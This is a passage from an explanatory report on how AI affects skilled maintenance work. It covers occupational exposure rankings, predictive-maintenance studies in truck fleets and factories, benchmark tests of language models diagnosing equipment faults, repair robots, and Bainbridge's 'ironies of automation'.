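The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published with the 2026 projections, combines five attempts to rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Of the three theoretical rankings, one uses people's answers about whether ten applications of AI are related to the abilities a job requires, and two use judgments of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two are based on observed use, and match records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do to the tasks in each occupation. The agency converts every score to a rank among occupations, takes the median rank of the theoretical sources and that of the observed ones, and sorts 831 occupations into four groups from low to very high. TechInformed reports that 206 are in the top group, including web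 developers and customer service representatives.

Mechanics rank near the other end. Singulariki's *Job outlook*, a website that draws on two of the same theoretical studies, rates their overlap with AI as "Low". This is expected from measures built around language models, which can't do physical repairs such as pressing in a bearing.

The rating is less informative about the rest of the job. The mechanic in the earlier example spends 40 percent of the week on vibration checks, 20 percent on diagnosis, 30 percent on repairs and 10 percent on records. Suppose a language model could halve the time for records by itself, but could halve the time for diagnosis only with extra software built around it. One common version of the score gives full weight to tasks the model speeds up by itself and half weight to those that need extra software. If tasks count by the time they take, the mechanic scores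 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 20 percent. Sensors that took over the vibration checks would remove 40 percent of the week's work but add nothing to the score, because they are not language models.

The scores also treat tasks as independent. Diagnosis counts the same as any other task that takes a fifth of the week, although it may be the main reason a plant needs a trained mechanic rather than a newcomer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that its sources don't account for such bottlenecks or distinguish automating a task from helping someone do it. It also notes that the theoretical scores are based on AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. Models have improved a great deal since then. The usage records are newer, but they don't show whether the person asking Claude about a gearbox was a mechanic at work or a hobbyist at home.

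So far, exposure scores have been poor predictors of job losses. The economist Gad Levanon compared two of the rankings behind the agency's categories with changes in employment up to 2025 and found that higher exposure on one of them was correlated with job growth (+0.28). Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while many of the professional jobs that the rankings had marked as exposed grew faster. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) put the probability that computers could take over mechanics' jobs at 67 percent, but employers have added 100,000 mechanics since 2016.

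## How does predictive maintenance change the work of skilled technicians?

Predictive maintenance usually leaves repair decisions and the repairs themselves to technicians, but it changes which machines they open and how often. The most detailed evidence comes from an American truck fleet, where an AI tool saved money mainly by helping technicians avoid unnecessary engine repairs. There is less evidence from factories, particularly on staffing.

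### From sensor reading to repair

To build a failure-prediction system, an engineer starts with a table of past cases. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, built such a table for truck engines while studying a commercial tool. Each row describes one truck in one week. The columns give the highest, lowest and average reading from each of 48 sensors, how much the readings varied, and whether any of 334 common fault codes appeared. The truck's computer issues a fault code when a reading breaks one of the manufacturer's rules. Another column records whether the engine broke down.

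The engineer then fits a model to the table. Harris and Yellen used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small sets of yes-or-no rules. One set might separate the weeks when the oil ran hot from the other weeks, then divide the hot weeks by whether a coolant fault appeared. The program adds the sets one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining errors. The engineer tests the model on rows that were not used to fit it, because a model can match old cases closely and still fail on new ones.

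A trained predictive maintenance model estimates each machine's probability of failure, and the software raises an alert when the estimate exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. A technician, operator or planner then weighs the alert against the cost of the repair, the supply of parts and the other jobs waiting. Some newer models forecast a range instead of a single figure. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) applies this approach to a manufacturer's data from several sites.

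Fitting the model is often the easy part. In Transport Topics' *AI Moves From Buzzword to Practical Tool*, a fleet manager said machine learning was no more than 5 percent of the data scientists' work, and that most of the work went into cleaning data and asking the right question. Repairs also make predictions harder to check, because nobody can know whether a repaired engine would otherwise have broken down the following week. Harris and Yellen therefore scored technicians' predictions using only the weeks without a repair.

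### How false alarms and missed failures trade off

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 pumps, and 20 will fail within a month unless someone intervenes. A high alert threshold produces few alerts and misses many failures, while a low one catches most failures but sends technicians to many healthy pumps. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) puts the cost of a missed failure at $25,000 and describes a 50-to-1 cost ratio between missed failures and false alarms as typical of manufacturing. At that ratio, a false alarm costs $500. The alert counts below are invented, and the costs exclude planned repairs of the failures the system catches.

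| Threshold | Failures caught (of 20) | False alarms | Cost if a missed failure costs $25,000 | Cost if a missed failure costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 10 | $305,000 | $65,000 |
| Medium | 14 | 60 | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Low | 18 | 200 | $150,000 | $110,000 |

When a missed failure costs $25,000, the low threshold is the cheapest, although 200 of its 218 alerts are false. If each false alarm takes two hours to check, technicians spend 400 hours a month on healthy pumps. They would probably trust the high threshold more, because 8 of its 18 alerts are real, but it would cost the company twice as much.

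Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the alert threshold. A program that never raised an alert would be right about 980 of the 1,000 pumps, or 98 percent, but would prevent no failures. At the low threshold, the system is right about only 80 percent. Better predictions may also be worthless if they only distinguish more finely among healthy pumps, because no maintenance decision changes. *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics* (2025) proposes a framework for this problem that combines prediction with the choice of when to do maintenance.

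### What happened in a truck fleet

Harris and Yellen studied a company that makes consumer goods and delivers them across the United States in its own trucks. Several hundred technicians decide when to repair the trucks' engines, and each typically looks after 30 to 60 trucks. On an ordinary day, a heavy truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes. Technicians said that a very high proportion of the codes were false alarms, and nobody could follow them all.

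In March 2020 the company bought an AI tool, which Harris and Yellen call PredictFix. It raises an alert when it predicts a high risk of a particular failure, such as an overheating engine or a coolant leak. Fleet managers label each type of alert as high or medium severity. The tool uses only readings and codes that technicians could already see, so any benefit came from making this information easier to use. It does not recommend repairs or consider their cost.

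The study compares 530 trucks in about the six months before the tool arrived with 693 trucks between March 2021 and November 2022. It covers only repairs that technicians chose to do, not scheduled servicing.

High-severity alerts preceded 21.4 percent of breakdowns and appeared in only 2.3 percent of truck-weeks without a breakdown. But breakdowns are rare, occurring in about 1.5 percent of truck-weeks. In 10,000 truck-weeks there would be about 150 breakdowns, 32 of them preceded by alerts, and about 227 false alarms. On these figures, a truck with an alert has a 12 percent chance of breaking down that week, compared with about 1.2 percent for a truck without one. The true risk after an alert is somewhat higher, because technicians repaired some of those trucks before they broke down, and those alerts are counted as false alarms.

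To measure how technicians responded to the tool's alerts, Harris and Yellen trained a second model to reproduce them and used it to estimate when the tool would have raised alerts before technicians had it. In that earlier period, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair a truck in a week that would have brought an alert than in the week before, so they were already noticing some of the danger signs. Once they had the tool, the increase was 26.3 points. The alerts therefore added 18 points, which is a lot when the chance of a repair in any given week is 10.5 percent. Even so, technicians repaired the truck in only 36.6 percent of the weeks with a high-severity alert.

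### Why repairs and breakdowns did not fall

A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the tool had no effect. Technicians repaired 10.8 percent of trucks per week before it arrived and about 10.5 percent afterwards. Weekly breakdowns rose from 1.4 to 1.7 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

Harris and Yellen attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the cost of repairs at about the same time. The average repair bill rose by $128 from about $600, and garages had more open jobs per truck. Higher costs could explain why breakdowns didn't fall, since technicians would have put off some repairs. But higher costs should also have reduced the number of repairs, which hardly changed.

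Two other effects of the pandemic may have pushed repairs back up. Parts were scarce, so a technician who had the right part might use it early in case they couldn't find one later. Costs also varied more from week to week, which would have given technicians more chances to do a repair cheaply.

To separate the tool from these changes, Harris and Yellen modelled the technician's decision. The basic rule is to repair the truck if

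ρ(x) > c / B

Here x is the state of the truck, ρ(x) is the technician's own estimate of the chance of a breakdown, c is the cost of the repair and B is the cost of a breakdown. The comparison is like the one behind the decision to stop the shaking pump, but the costs go beyond parts and labour, since a breakdown can delay a delivery to a shop and annoy a driver the company wants to keep. The full model also accounts for how a repair this week makes one less necessary next week.

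A technician who does fewer repairs may think the engines are safer or may find repairs more expensive. Harris and Yellen could distinguish these reasons because they had the same sensor data as the technicians. Temperature readings indicate the risk of a breakdown but don't affect how busy the garage is, so the researchers could infer technicians' beliefs about risk from how repairs varied with the readings. They could infer part of the cost of a repair from how repairs varied with the queue of open jobs, which affects that cost but not the condition of the engine.

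Harris and Yellen estimated technicians' beliefs about breakdown risk for each period and checked them against actual breakdowns. They measured accuracy as the probability that technicians rate a truck that is about to break down as riskier than one that isn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy rose from 0.598 without the tool to 0.704 with it. The best computer model they could build from the same data scored 0.779, so the tool closed 59 percent of the gap between the technicians and the model.

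The researchers then simulated 500,000 truck-years each for the beliefs technicians held before the tool, the beliefs they held afterwards, and perfect knowledge of the risk, keeping repair costs at their pre-pandemic level. With the tool, technicians saved $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, and $480 if it costs $10,000. People at the company considered $5,000 and $10,000 the low and high ends of a reasonable estimate. At $5,000, perfect knowledge would have saved only another $43, so the tool achieved 85 percent of the possible savings from better decisions.

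The savings came from spending about $300 less per truck per year on repairs, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. Without the tool, technicians sometimes greatly overestimated the risk and did expensive repairs for little reason. The managers had bought the tool to find trucks likely to break down, but it was more useful for identifying trucks that were safe to leave alone. This is partly because, at $5,000 per breakdown, a repair is worth up to about $620 after an alert (12.4 percent of $5,000) but only about $60 without one.

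The most doubtful assumption is that technicians knew nothing about an engine's condition beyond what the data contained. A technician may hear a knock or talk to the driver. If technicians stopped relying on such clues and followed the alerts instead, their decisions would match the sensor data more closely. The model's estimate of their judgement could then rise even if they were no better at predicting breakdowns overall. The flat breakdown rate fits this explanation too. Harris and Yellen argue that modern trucks have so many sensors that technicians know little the data doesn't show, which is more plausible for an engine than for an old factory pump with one vibration sensor.

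### What the truck study implies for the amount of work

The technicians still made the repair decisions, but in the simulation they did fewer repairs. A truck with a 10.5 percent chance of a repair each week gets about 5.5 repairs a year, so 100 trucks get about 550. If the skipped repairs cost $600 each, a saving of $300 per truck means 50 fewer repairs per 100 trucks, or about 9 percent. This estimate is rough because the saving includes the cost of taking a truck off the road as well as the repair bill. The extra breakdowns would replace little of the lost work, because at $5,000 each, an added breakdown cost of $60 per truck is about one more breakdown a year for every 83 trucks.

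Harris and Yellen did not measure employment, hours or pay, and the actual number of repairs per truck barely changed, so their results don't show that the company needed fewer technicians. But they show how a tool that leaves every decision to a person can still reduce the work, by cutting the number of jobs per machine in the staffing calculation.

According to Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise, the effect on pay depends partly on whether the alerts help newcomers or veterans more. The truck study does not compare the two groups. Harris (2025) lists a project to study which workers benefit from AI as still in progress.

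Predictive maintenance may also affect how technicians protect themselves from blame. Harris and Yellen suggest that a technician who used to repair too much out of caution could feel safer waiting when there is no alert, because the missing alert is a defence if the truck then breaks down. It seems just as likely that technicians would feel pressure to do some repairs only because the system records the alert, and they would have to explain ignoring it if they turned out to be wrong.

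### Why technicians reject alerts

Technicians in the truck fleet left almost two in three serious alerts without a repair that week and still made nearly the best decisions possible, because many repairs were too expensive for the risk. An ignored alert is therefore not necessarily a sign of resistance to the technology, though managers may see it that way.

Users sometimes reject predictive maintenance systems for poor reasons, and sometimes because the systems are bad. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why people refuse machine-generated advice and draws on discussions with six experts. It concludes that people are more likely to accept predictive maintenance when they trust the model and its makers, have control over the decision, have enough mental capacity to deal with the advice, and when the choice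 of who decides is sensible. Six interviews are a small test, but these conditions match problems that other researchers and maintenance staff describe.

False alarms that nobody can explain reduce trust in a system. According to *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026), plant operators and maintenance technicians will turn a system off the first time this happens. The paper gives no measurement for this, and technicians at the truck fleet, a counterexample, were still responding to alerts more than a year after the tool arrived. Even so, the threshold matters for trust, because at the low setting in the pump example more than nine in ten alerts are false, and a new user will probably see a false one on the first day.

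An explanation of a model's prediction can help if technicians can use it. Joseph Cohen and Xun Huan, in the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026), warn that people may not trust even a very accurate model if its explanations do not reflect how the system really behaves. They worry that people will rely on AI too much as well as that they will resist it. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a review of research on explainable AI, concludes that explanations also have to fit the way maintenance staff work and think. For example, a chart that ranks 48 sensors by influence is little use to a mechanic who wants to know which bearing to inspect.

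Control over a predictive maintenance system includes the freedom to test it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical plant operator who deliberately ignores an alert to replace a pump because they have a spare ready and want to find out whether the prediction is right. This is sensible, because an operator who obeys every alert never learns which ones were false. But it is suitable only where a failure would be safe and inexpensive, and operators can't do it if their company punishes every ignored alert.

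Predictive maintenance can shift work from one occupation to another, depending on who judges the warnings. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a predictive-maintenance project in a German carmaker's chassis division, which employs about 1,500 people. The software issued a warning when sensor readings crossed certain limits, and the plant operator, not a mechanic, judged whether the warning mattered. Interviews with an operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner produced a list of 77 challenges, some of which burdened the operators and put their trust in the system at risk. Managers discussed letting only selected "key users" adapt the warnings, which might keep the settings consistent but would leave everyone else unable to correct a warning they knew was wrong.

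Companies differ in who makes maintenance decisions. *Behavioral Maintenance Management* (Van Oudenhoven, 2025) describes interviews at two companies, one where only planners make these decisions and another where technicians make them too. BIC Magazine reports that the audience at a discussion with staff from Flint Hills and CHS debated whether craftspeople or engineers should see a new anomaly first. If engineers always see anomalies first, mechanics receive a finished diagnosis and get less practice at making their own.

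*Closing Status Gap Between Maintenance and AI*, an article in the trade magazine Reliable Plant, describes a tour of a plant with more than 300 wireless sensors and a dashboard full of green and yellow lights. Within the first 50 feet, the visitor saw a conveyor motor shaking badly. The article uses the story to argue that predictions are worthless without enough people to act on them. One motor proves little, but it illustrates the risk of dropping inspection rounds once sensors are installed. A person walking past can notice a fault on a machine that has no sensor, or one whose sensor has failed.

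### What factories have found

Good studies of maintenance in real factories have long been scarce. Bokrantz, Skoogh and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Maintenance*, cite an earlier review that found real-world evidence in only 82 of several thousand articles. Their focus groups and interviews with 113 people from 22 Swedish companies produced a list of research questions, including whether modernised maintenance improves a plant's performance.

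Newer studies often report large gains, but their designs are weak. *IoT and Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) reports that average downtime fell from 14 to 5 hours per machine per month after engineers installed sensors and a prediction model at several industrial test sites. The researchers tracked downtime for three months and compared it with the same machines' earlier record. A plant tends to install such a system after a period of high downtime, so some recovery would have followed anyway. Tracking similar machines without the system would have shown how much.

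*Digitalization-Based Predictive Maintenance Systems, Internet of Things Sensor Networks* (2026) covers more companies, combining the financial accounts of 62 Slovak car-industry firms from 2018 to 2023 with a survey of their maintenance technology. Average operating expenses rose from €8.7 million in 2021 to €11.6 million in 2023, which the study attributes partly to the cost of introducing predictive maintenance and related systems. Inflation must also have contributed. Firms that used more digital technology had higher sales, even after adjustment for company size, but successful firms can also afford more technology.

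Many of the firms adopted predictive maintenance during the pandemic, when average sales fell from about €50 million in 2019 to €12.4 million in 2021. Comparing their accounts before and after adoption cannot separate the software's effect from that of such a large shock. The study still treats the later recovery in sales as a sign that the systems reduced downtime, although it did not measure downtime. Its scenarios of lower downtime and cost rely on estimates from the consultancies McKinsey and Deloitte, such as McKinsey's estimate of an 18 to 25 percent reduction in maintenance costs.

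If a reduction of that size is real, it could affect a plant's prices and sales more than in the earlier staffing example, where maintenance labour was only 5 percent of costs. Jamshidi and colleagues put total maintenance at 15 to 60 percent of the cost of goods, depending on the industry.

Results also seem to depend on the expertise a company already has. Fontanelli, Guerini and Miniaci (2025), in *Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics*, found that productivity growth was more volatile in French firms that bought AI from outside suppliers, but not in firms that developed their own. The effect was weaker among buyers that employed a larger share of computing engineers and technicians. The study covers AI in general, and these technicians look after information systems rather than production machines, so it supports keeping people who understand the software but offers little evidence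 about mechanics.

None of these factory studies reports how many maintenance workers a plant employed before and after it adopted the technology. Companies that sell or use predictive systems publish labour figures, mostly for trucks, but these claims have no comparison group, and the companies have an incentive to choose their best cases. PYMNTS's *AI Targets Trucking’s $15 Billion Breakdown Problem* reports that connected systems from Volvo and Mack cut diagnosis time by 70 percent and repair time by 25 percent. If these are separate savings, a job with one hour of diagnosis and three of repair would take about 2.6 hours instead of 4.

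Other claims are harder to interpret. *New data reveals AI-predictive vehicle maintenance may save time, boost safety* cites the website Tech.co for savings of up to $8,268 a year on technician costs, about an eighth of a typical American mechanic's annual pay. That figure is a maximum, so the usual saving is lower. According to Transport Topics' *AI Provides a Predictive Edge for Fleet Maintenance*, the trucking company Knight-Swift says its tools prevent up to 15 tows a month, which implies fewer emergencies but not necessarily fewer repairs.

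Predictive maintenance can also create repair work. In Transport Topics' *Smarter Maintenance*, the truck-leasing company Penske reports more than 95,000 proactive repairs in a year. Some of these will have replaced a larger repair after a breakdown, and others may have been on engines that would have kept running. Without knowing how many there were of each, we can't tell whether Penske's technicians had more work or less as a result.

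## Can AI diagnose and repair machines without a skilled mechanic?

Failure-prediction software can warn a plant that a pump is about to break down, but somebody still has to work out why and take the pump apart. Language models have become good at suggesting causes, at least in written tests, but robots have made much less progress at taking pumps apart. A plant without skilled mechanics would therefore need an inexperienced worker to do the physical work by following the software's instructions. Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement, but hardly ever in a factory.

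### Diagnosis on paper

Ordinary monitoring software raises an alert when readings meet a rule that an engineer has written, such as an air damper being less than 15 percent open for two hours. The alerts rarely include advice on what the technician should check next. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can provide that advice. Its 6,690 multiple-choice questions are based on 118 rules for 16 types of equipment. Specialists with 10 to 15 years' experience wrote the rules and listed likely causes for each. The team, mostly from IBM, took the wrong options from the lists for dissimilar rules. Most of the equipment heats, cools or ventilates buildings, and 58 percent of the questions concern air-handling units. The test covers pumps, boilers and compressors, which factories also use, but not robots, conveyors or machine tools.

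These are some of the results, as the percentage of right answers averaged over the types of equipment:

| | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 69.9 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.8 | 47.2 |
| Word-matching program | 52.7 | 38.9 |

The word-matching program picks the option whose wording is closest to the question's. It did far better than chance, so the wording often hints at the correct answer, and with ten options it beat 14 of the 29 language models. The leading models relied on these hints much less. When the team blanked out every word that a question shared with only one of its options, the scores of the four best models fell by about 2 points.

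Performance fell further when the team reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "below" a limit became "above" it, and added "None of the above" as the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63 percent of the time, and none of the eight models in this test chose "None of the above" more than 24 percent of the time. The models seem to recognise the kind of alert and recall the usual remedy without checking whether the readings support it. That is good enough for a common fault, but another new bearing would not fix the pump that kept wrecking its bearings because the plant had hung it vertically.

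Each extra calculation or comparison in a question also cut Claude Opus 4.6's odds of answering correctly by 47 percent, which would lower a 75 percent chance of success to about 61 percent. Its score on pump questions fell 27 points, to below 35 percent, when the number of answer options rose from four to ten. The team says this is because a pump's rules depend on flow and pressure readings from several sensors at once.

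People did not do well either. Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the four-option questions and averaged 45 percent, with scores ranging from 25 to 67.5 percent. Four of the nine had worked directly with air-handling units or chillers, but they answered only 43.8 percent of the air-handling questions and 41.7 percent of the chiller questions correctly. The 29 models averaged 56 percent on the same 40 questions, and seven of them beat the best person.

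This is weaker evidence that AI can replace skilled mechanics than it looks. Most of the practitioners had monitoring jobs, in which they watch sensor data and pass difficult faults on to someone else. None had a specialist qualification in finding such faults. The models outscored these practitioners, but De Silva and colleagues did not test the specialists who receive the difficult faults, and they do not claim that the models match them.

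The answer key may also have counted some sensible answers as wrong. Everyone on the panel missed the same 12 of the 40 questions, although the people who wrote the rules had graded all 12 as entry-level. If nine people guessed at random among four options, they would all miss about 3 questions in 40. Either a shared misconception or a key that depends on knowing how the rule writers think must have steered the practitioners away from the official answers. The team's printed sample question has four options, including "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt", which a mechanic could reasonably regard as the same diagnosis. The best model got 10 of the 12 right, so the official answers were at least predictable from what models learn in training.

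Before a plant lets software decide alone, it needs to know how many more mistakes the software makes than the plant's own mechanic. In the earlier example, the break-even point was four extra mistakes per 100 diagnoses. *DiagnosticIQ* gives an error rate for the software, but not for a skilled mechanic who can inspect the machine in person.

The models' developers have released stronger ones since the test, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Progress on these questions had been fairly slow until then. The best score rose by 8 points between OpenAI's o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, rose by 19. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 6 points lower than a Sonnet model from February 2025.

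### Questions without options

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 991 open-ended questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Three of the models were closed (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1) and three were open (DeepSeek 3.2, Qwen 3.6 and Llama 4 Maverick). Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote a reference answer to each question, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the replies.

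GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84 out of 1 on English questions about data recovery, though the grader came from the same company, which may have raised GPT-5.4's score. Phone repair was the hardest subject and by far the most dangerous, because of the batteries. Fewer than a quarter of the phone answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 were rated safe. Most models also did worse in Bangla than in English, which matters to plants whose mechanics work in a less common language.

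Many of the errors were in the order of steps. GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended disk-repair software before the user had copied the failing disk, which risks permanent data loss. A mechanic could do similar harm by rerunning a pump to listen to the noise when its shaft is about to seize. GPT-5.4 also produced long checklists without identifying the most useful next step.

Other errors came from missing information. The models gave vague answers about faults in the iPhone's face-recognition system, and Rahman and colleagues point out that Apple withholds much of the relevant documentation and diagnostic software. A factory would face the same problem with any maintenance assistant, however good the model, if its machine supplier withheld its manuals.

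Each model had one attempt at each question and saw no photographs. In a real diagnosis, a technician takes a series of measurements, and each result affects what to measure next. An assistant that can ask for a temperature or a picture should do better than these scores suggest, if the person taking the readings does so correctly.

### Technicians who use an assistant

PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* describes a July 2026 Google report, which found that car technicians and industrial mechanics were using AI for live diagnosis and on-the-job learning, often by sending it photos. Workers in manual jobs used AI with images or video at about twice the average rate. Their use suggests that they find the answers helpful, but does not show how often the answers are right.

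An obvious test would be to give an AI assistant to a random half of a plant's technicians, then compare repair times and repeat failures between the two groups. No such trial with working maintenance technicians seems to have appeared by late 2026. Existing tests are very small. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), for example, three members of staff rated an equipment assistant's answers to six questions. The assistant drew on the manuals of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

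Suppliers report larger figures. According to IBM's *AI speeds industrial maintenance troubleshooting*, customers of a maintenance assistant called QuickBrain see about 25 percent less downtime during maintenance incidents. IBM attributes 10 percentage points of this to faster diagnosis and 15 to better repairs. The French Navy has the assistant on ten ships. These figures are a seller's summary of its customers' experience and deserve the same caution as the truck makers' claims about repair times.

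*Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), a laboratory study at Pennsylvania State University, is the closest thing to a controlled trial. Researchers built a small electric circuit that imitates the door sensor on a CNC machine and hid faults in it. Fifteen people searched for the faults with a fault tree, a traditional diagram that leads the user through possible causes in a fixed order. Another fifteen used a simulated AI aid that displayed each part's probability of failure. The fault-tree group took 477 seconds on average, 15 percent less than the AI group's 563. The groups reported similar workloads. The AI group replaced more healthy parts, though that difference could be due to chance.

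The experiment provides little evidence about real AI because its probabilities were random. The researchers set them so that a participant who followed either aid would need eight checks. This removed the main advantage of a good diagnostic model, which can put the most likely cause first. If the fault is in the last part on the fault tree, a technician may make seven needless checks before reaching it. Checks in the experiment took between 45 and 86 seconds on average, depending on the part, so an AI aid that saved two of them would have made up the 86-second difference. The experiment did measure the burden of reading a screen full of probabilities. The researchers calculated that showing only two options would reduce the mental load by 15 percent.

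The participants were also students with no experience of diagnosing such machines, so they might represent the newcomers a plant could hire to replace its mechanics, but not the mechanics themselves.

### Who gains from an assistant

If an AI assistant mainly helps weaker mechanics, experience loses some of its value, and Autor and Thompson's argument suggests that pay would fall too. The best recent evidence on whether assistants help weaker workers more comes from a very different job, customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer-service agents out of 5,940 for four weeks in early 2024. Much like a maintenance assistant, it suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and then a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

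On average, agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, and customers rated them slightly higher. The proportion of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. The averages hide large differences between agents, whom Ni and colleagues sorted into fifths by their earlier ratings:

| Agents, by earlier rating | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers returning within three days |
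|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Top fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

Alibaba's weakest customer service agents gained most from the assistant and the strongest got worse, even though the strongest used its suggestions in only 18 percent of their chats. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the strong agents' routine. Agents handle several chats at once, and the top fifth seem to have spent the time they saved on other customers, so the first customer waited longer for a reply. The evidence that they spent more time in other chats is statistically borderline. The researchers found little sign that strong agents received worse suggestions or trusted bad ones more.

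There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to mechanics. All the agents had less than a year in the job, so the "top" group were talented newcomers, not veterans. Mechanics usually repair one machine at a time, so they are less likely to have the problem of switching between customers. Much of the gain was in how customers felt about the conversation, and a faster or friendlier reply does not help repair a pump.

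At Alibaba, the closest equivalent of a successful repair is a customer not coming back with the same problem, and the assistant did not improve this for any of the five groups. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because company rules, which the assistant did not change, limited what agents could offer. A maintenance assistant might do better, because a correct diagnosis can change which part the mechanic replaces. But it could face similar limits, such as a missing spare part or a manager who will not stop the line.

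### The work that needs hands

Robots are most advanced at inspection. Four-legged machines such as Boston Dynamics' Spot can walk a set route through a plant, photograph gauges, take thermal images and listen for leaking air. They can inspect machines that have no sensors, so they could replace some of the inspection rounds that a factory drops when it installs sensors. But they only collect information and do not repair the machines.

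Humanoid robots have worked on production lines, mostly moving things. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Every part had the same shape and went into the same place, whereas repairs vary. Figure also reported that the forearm was the robot's main point of hardware failure, so the robots themselves needed someone to repair them.

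Companies have automated some repairs that recur on nearly identical surfaces. The Latvian company Aerones, for instance, uses robots to restore the worn front edges of wind-turbine blades. A factory's pumps, however, differ in model, age and position, and their bolts may have rusted. A mechanic repairing one has to loosen a stuck bolt without snapping it, reach behind a guard, and judge by feel whether a new bearing sits properly on its shaft.

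Cost is as much of an obstacle as dexterity. If a plant has 200 pumps and each needs one five-hour bearing change a year, the work takes 1,000 hours. A robot that could run for 6,000 hours a year but only change bearings would be idle five-sixths of the time. A humanoid that also carried parts between repairs would spread its cost over more work. General-purpose robots could therefore threaten repair jobs before a specialized bearing robot is worth building, but only if they can do the repair reliably.

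Until then, a plant that wants to do without mechanics needs other people to do the repairs. No factory study shows how well an untrained person carries out a repair on a machine's instructions, but *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which a robot breaks down and asks a bystander for help. In a browser game with 240 participants, some people wrote the robot's request and others tried to carry it out. The repair task was to find and connect two components with invented names such as "Vornak". "Experts" saw labels on the parts and "novices" did not.

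Given the same request, expert players succeeded 77 percent of the time and novices 60 percent. The gap was widest in the repair task, where novices did better when the request described a part's colour or shape as well as naming it. The team also had 70 people follow requests written by three fairly recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Experts succeeded in 74 percent of these attempts and novices in 57.5 percent.

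An assistant in a factory could do better than this, because the novice could ask which part it means or send a picture, whereas the game allowed no questions. But the game was also easier than real repair. Players connected parts on a screen, with no rusted bolts or risk of injury, and the experts were only players who could see the labels.

If a robot can explain its faults clearly to whoever is nearby, the plant no longer needs to call a mechanic for the simple ones. A line operator could reconnect a cable or replace a sensor. The mechanic would then see the robot only when the operator couldn't fix it, a situation that worried the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge more than forty years ago.

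### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge wrote about operators in process plants and aircraft, but her reasoning applies to any job that software partly takes over. An engineer who thinks people are unreliable automates everything that can be automated. People are left with the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

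People are badly suited to monitoring automated machines and to taking over when they fail. According to Bainbridge, they can watch attentively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens. When they have to take over, something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than the ordinary job required. But skill fades without use, and people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later operators would lack that experience. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems, which need human help least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

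In a hypothetical plant, 20 mechanics diagnose 1,000 faults a year, of which 50 are unusual. That is 50 faults per mechanic, and one in 20 is unusual. If an AI assistant diagnoses 800 of the ordinary faults, the mechanics are left with 200, or 10 each, and one in four is unusual. If an apprentice needs to diagnose about 150 faults before handling an unusual one alone, reaching that point would take 15 years instead of three.

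An apprentice millwright could complete all the required hours of paid work by fitting parts that an AI assistant had chosen, and qualify with very little practice at diagnosing faults.

### Is there evidence of skill loss?

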